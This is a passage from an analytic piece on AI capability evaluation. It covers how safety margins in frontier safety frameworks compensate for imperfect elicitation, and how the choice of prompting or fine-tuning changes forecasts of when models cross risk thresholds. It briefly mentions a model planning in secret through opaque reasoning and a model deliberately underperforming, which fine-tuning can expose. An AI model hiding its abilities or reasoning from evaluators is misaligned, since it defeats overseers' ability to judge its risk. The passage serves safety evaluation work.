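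*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats conservative thresholds as a way to compensate for imperfect elicitation. In the forecast formula, halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling the gap factor, so either change makes the example's date 12 months earlier.

Anthropic designed the tests in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) with a safety margin, so that they would raise the alarm when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. The policy also treated an ability as present if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring it out.

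That sixfold margin also had to cover growth between tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model could pass the alarm level just after one test and be almost four times beyond it by the next. That would leave only a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for abilities the tests had failed to elicit. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so missing one good method could have used up the whole margin.

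Anthropic has since changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports and calls for developers to make strong arguments for safety, on the grounds that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. This is more flexible, but outsiders can check a stated factor more easily than an argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another framework for giving too little detail on the elicitation methods and forecasts meant to show that its "safety buffer" was wide enough.

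A large margin may count abilities that no deployed model would use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers should match the effort of a motivated bad actor and that going further is "likely too conservative". There is always some way to improve a model's score, so a tester who counts every improvement has no natural place to stop. The paper still describes the right amount of effort as an open question.

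This argument can go further for opaque reasoning, because a deployed model normally runs with fixed weights and nobody trains it on hundreds of thousands of immediate answers before it responds. If an ability appears only after such training, a model without that training probably can't use it to plan in secret. A forecast that included the ability would give the date when someone could build a dangerous model, which may be years before an ordinary model becomes dangerous.

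The argument is much weaker when a little training is enough to bring out the ability, because a routine update could then do the same, and so could an unusual prompt among the millions a deployed model receives. Fine-tuning is also useful as a test even if no user will do it, because it can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

The choice of what to count can matter more than any other input. With the same assumed threshold, measured length and doubling time as before, and invented gap factors:

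| What counts as ability | Gap factor | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 48 months |
| Best prompt | 2 | 36 months |
| Light fine-tuning | 4 | 24 months |
| Heavy training | 16 | 0 months |

The most sensible basis for assessing a deployed model is its performance with the best prompt, with light fine-tuning as a check for hidden ability. Forecasts about later models should include any ability that light fine-tuning brings out, since the next generation may show it without fine-tuning. Results from heavy training belong in a separate forecast of what developers could build if they tried.

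A developer can then choose the margin based on the probability of being too late that it will accept. Suppose it wants a 90% chance of having safeguards in place before models cross the threshold. In the earlier example, it would have 17 months to prepare them if it ignored the gap, but less than two months if it included a median gap factor of 2 and the wider range. Adding a further margin for missed ability would count the gap twice.
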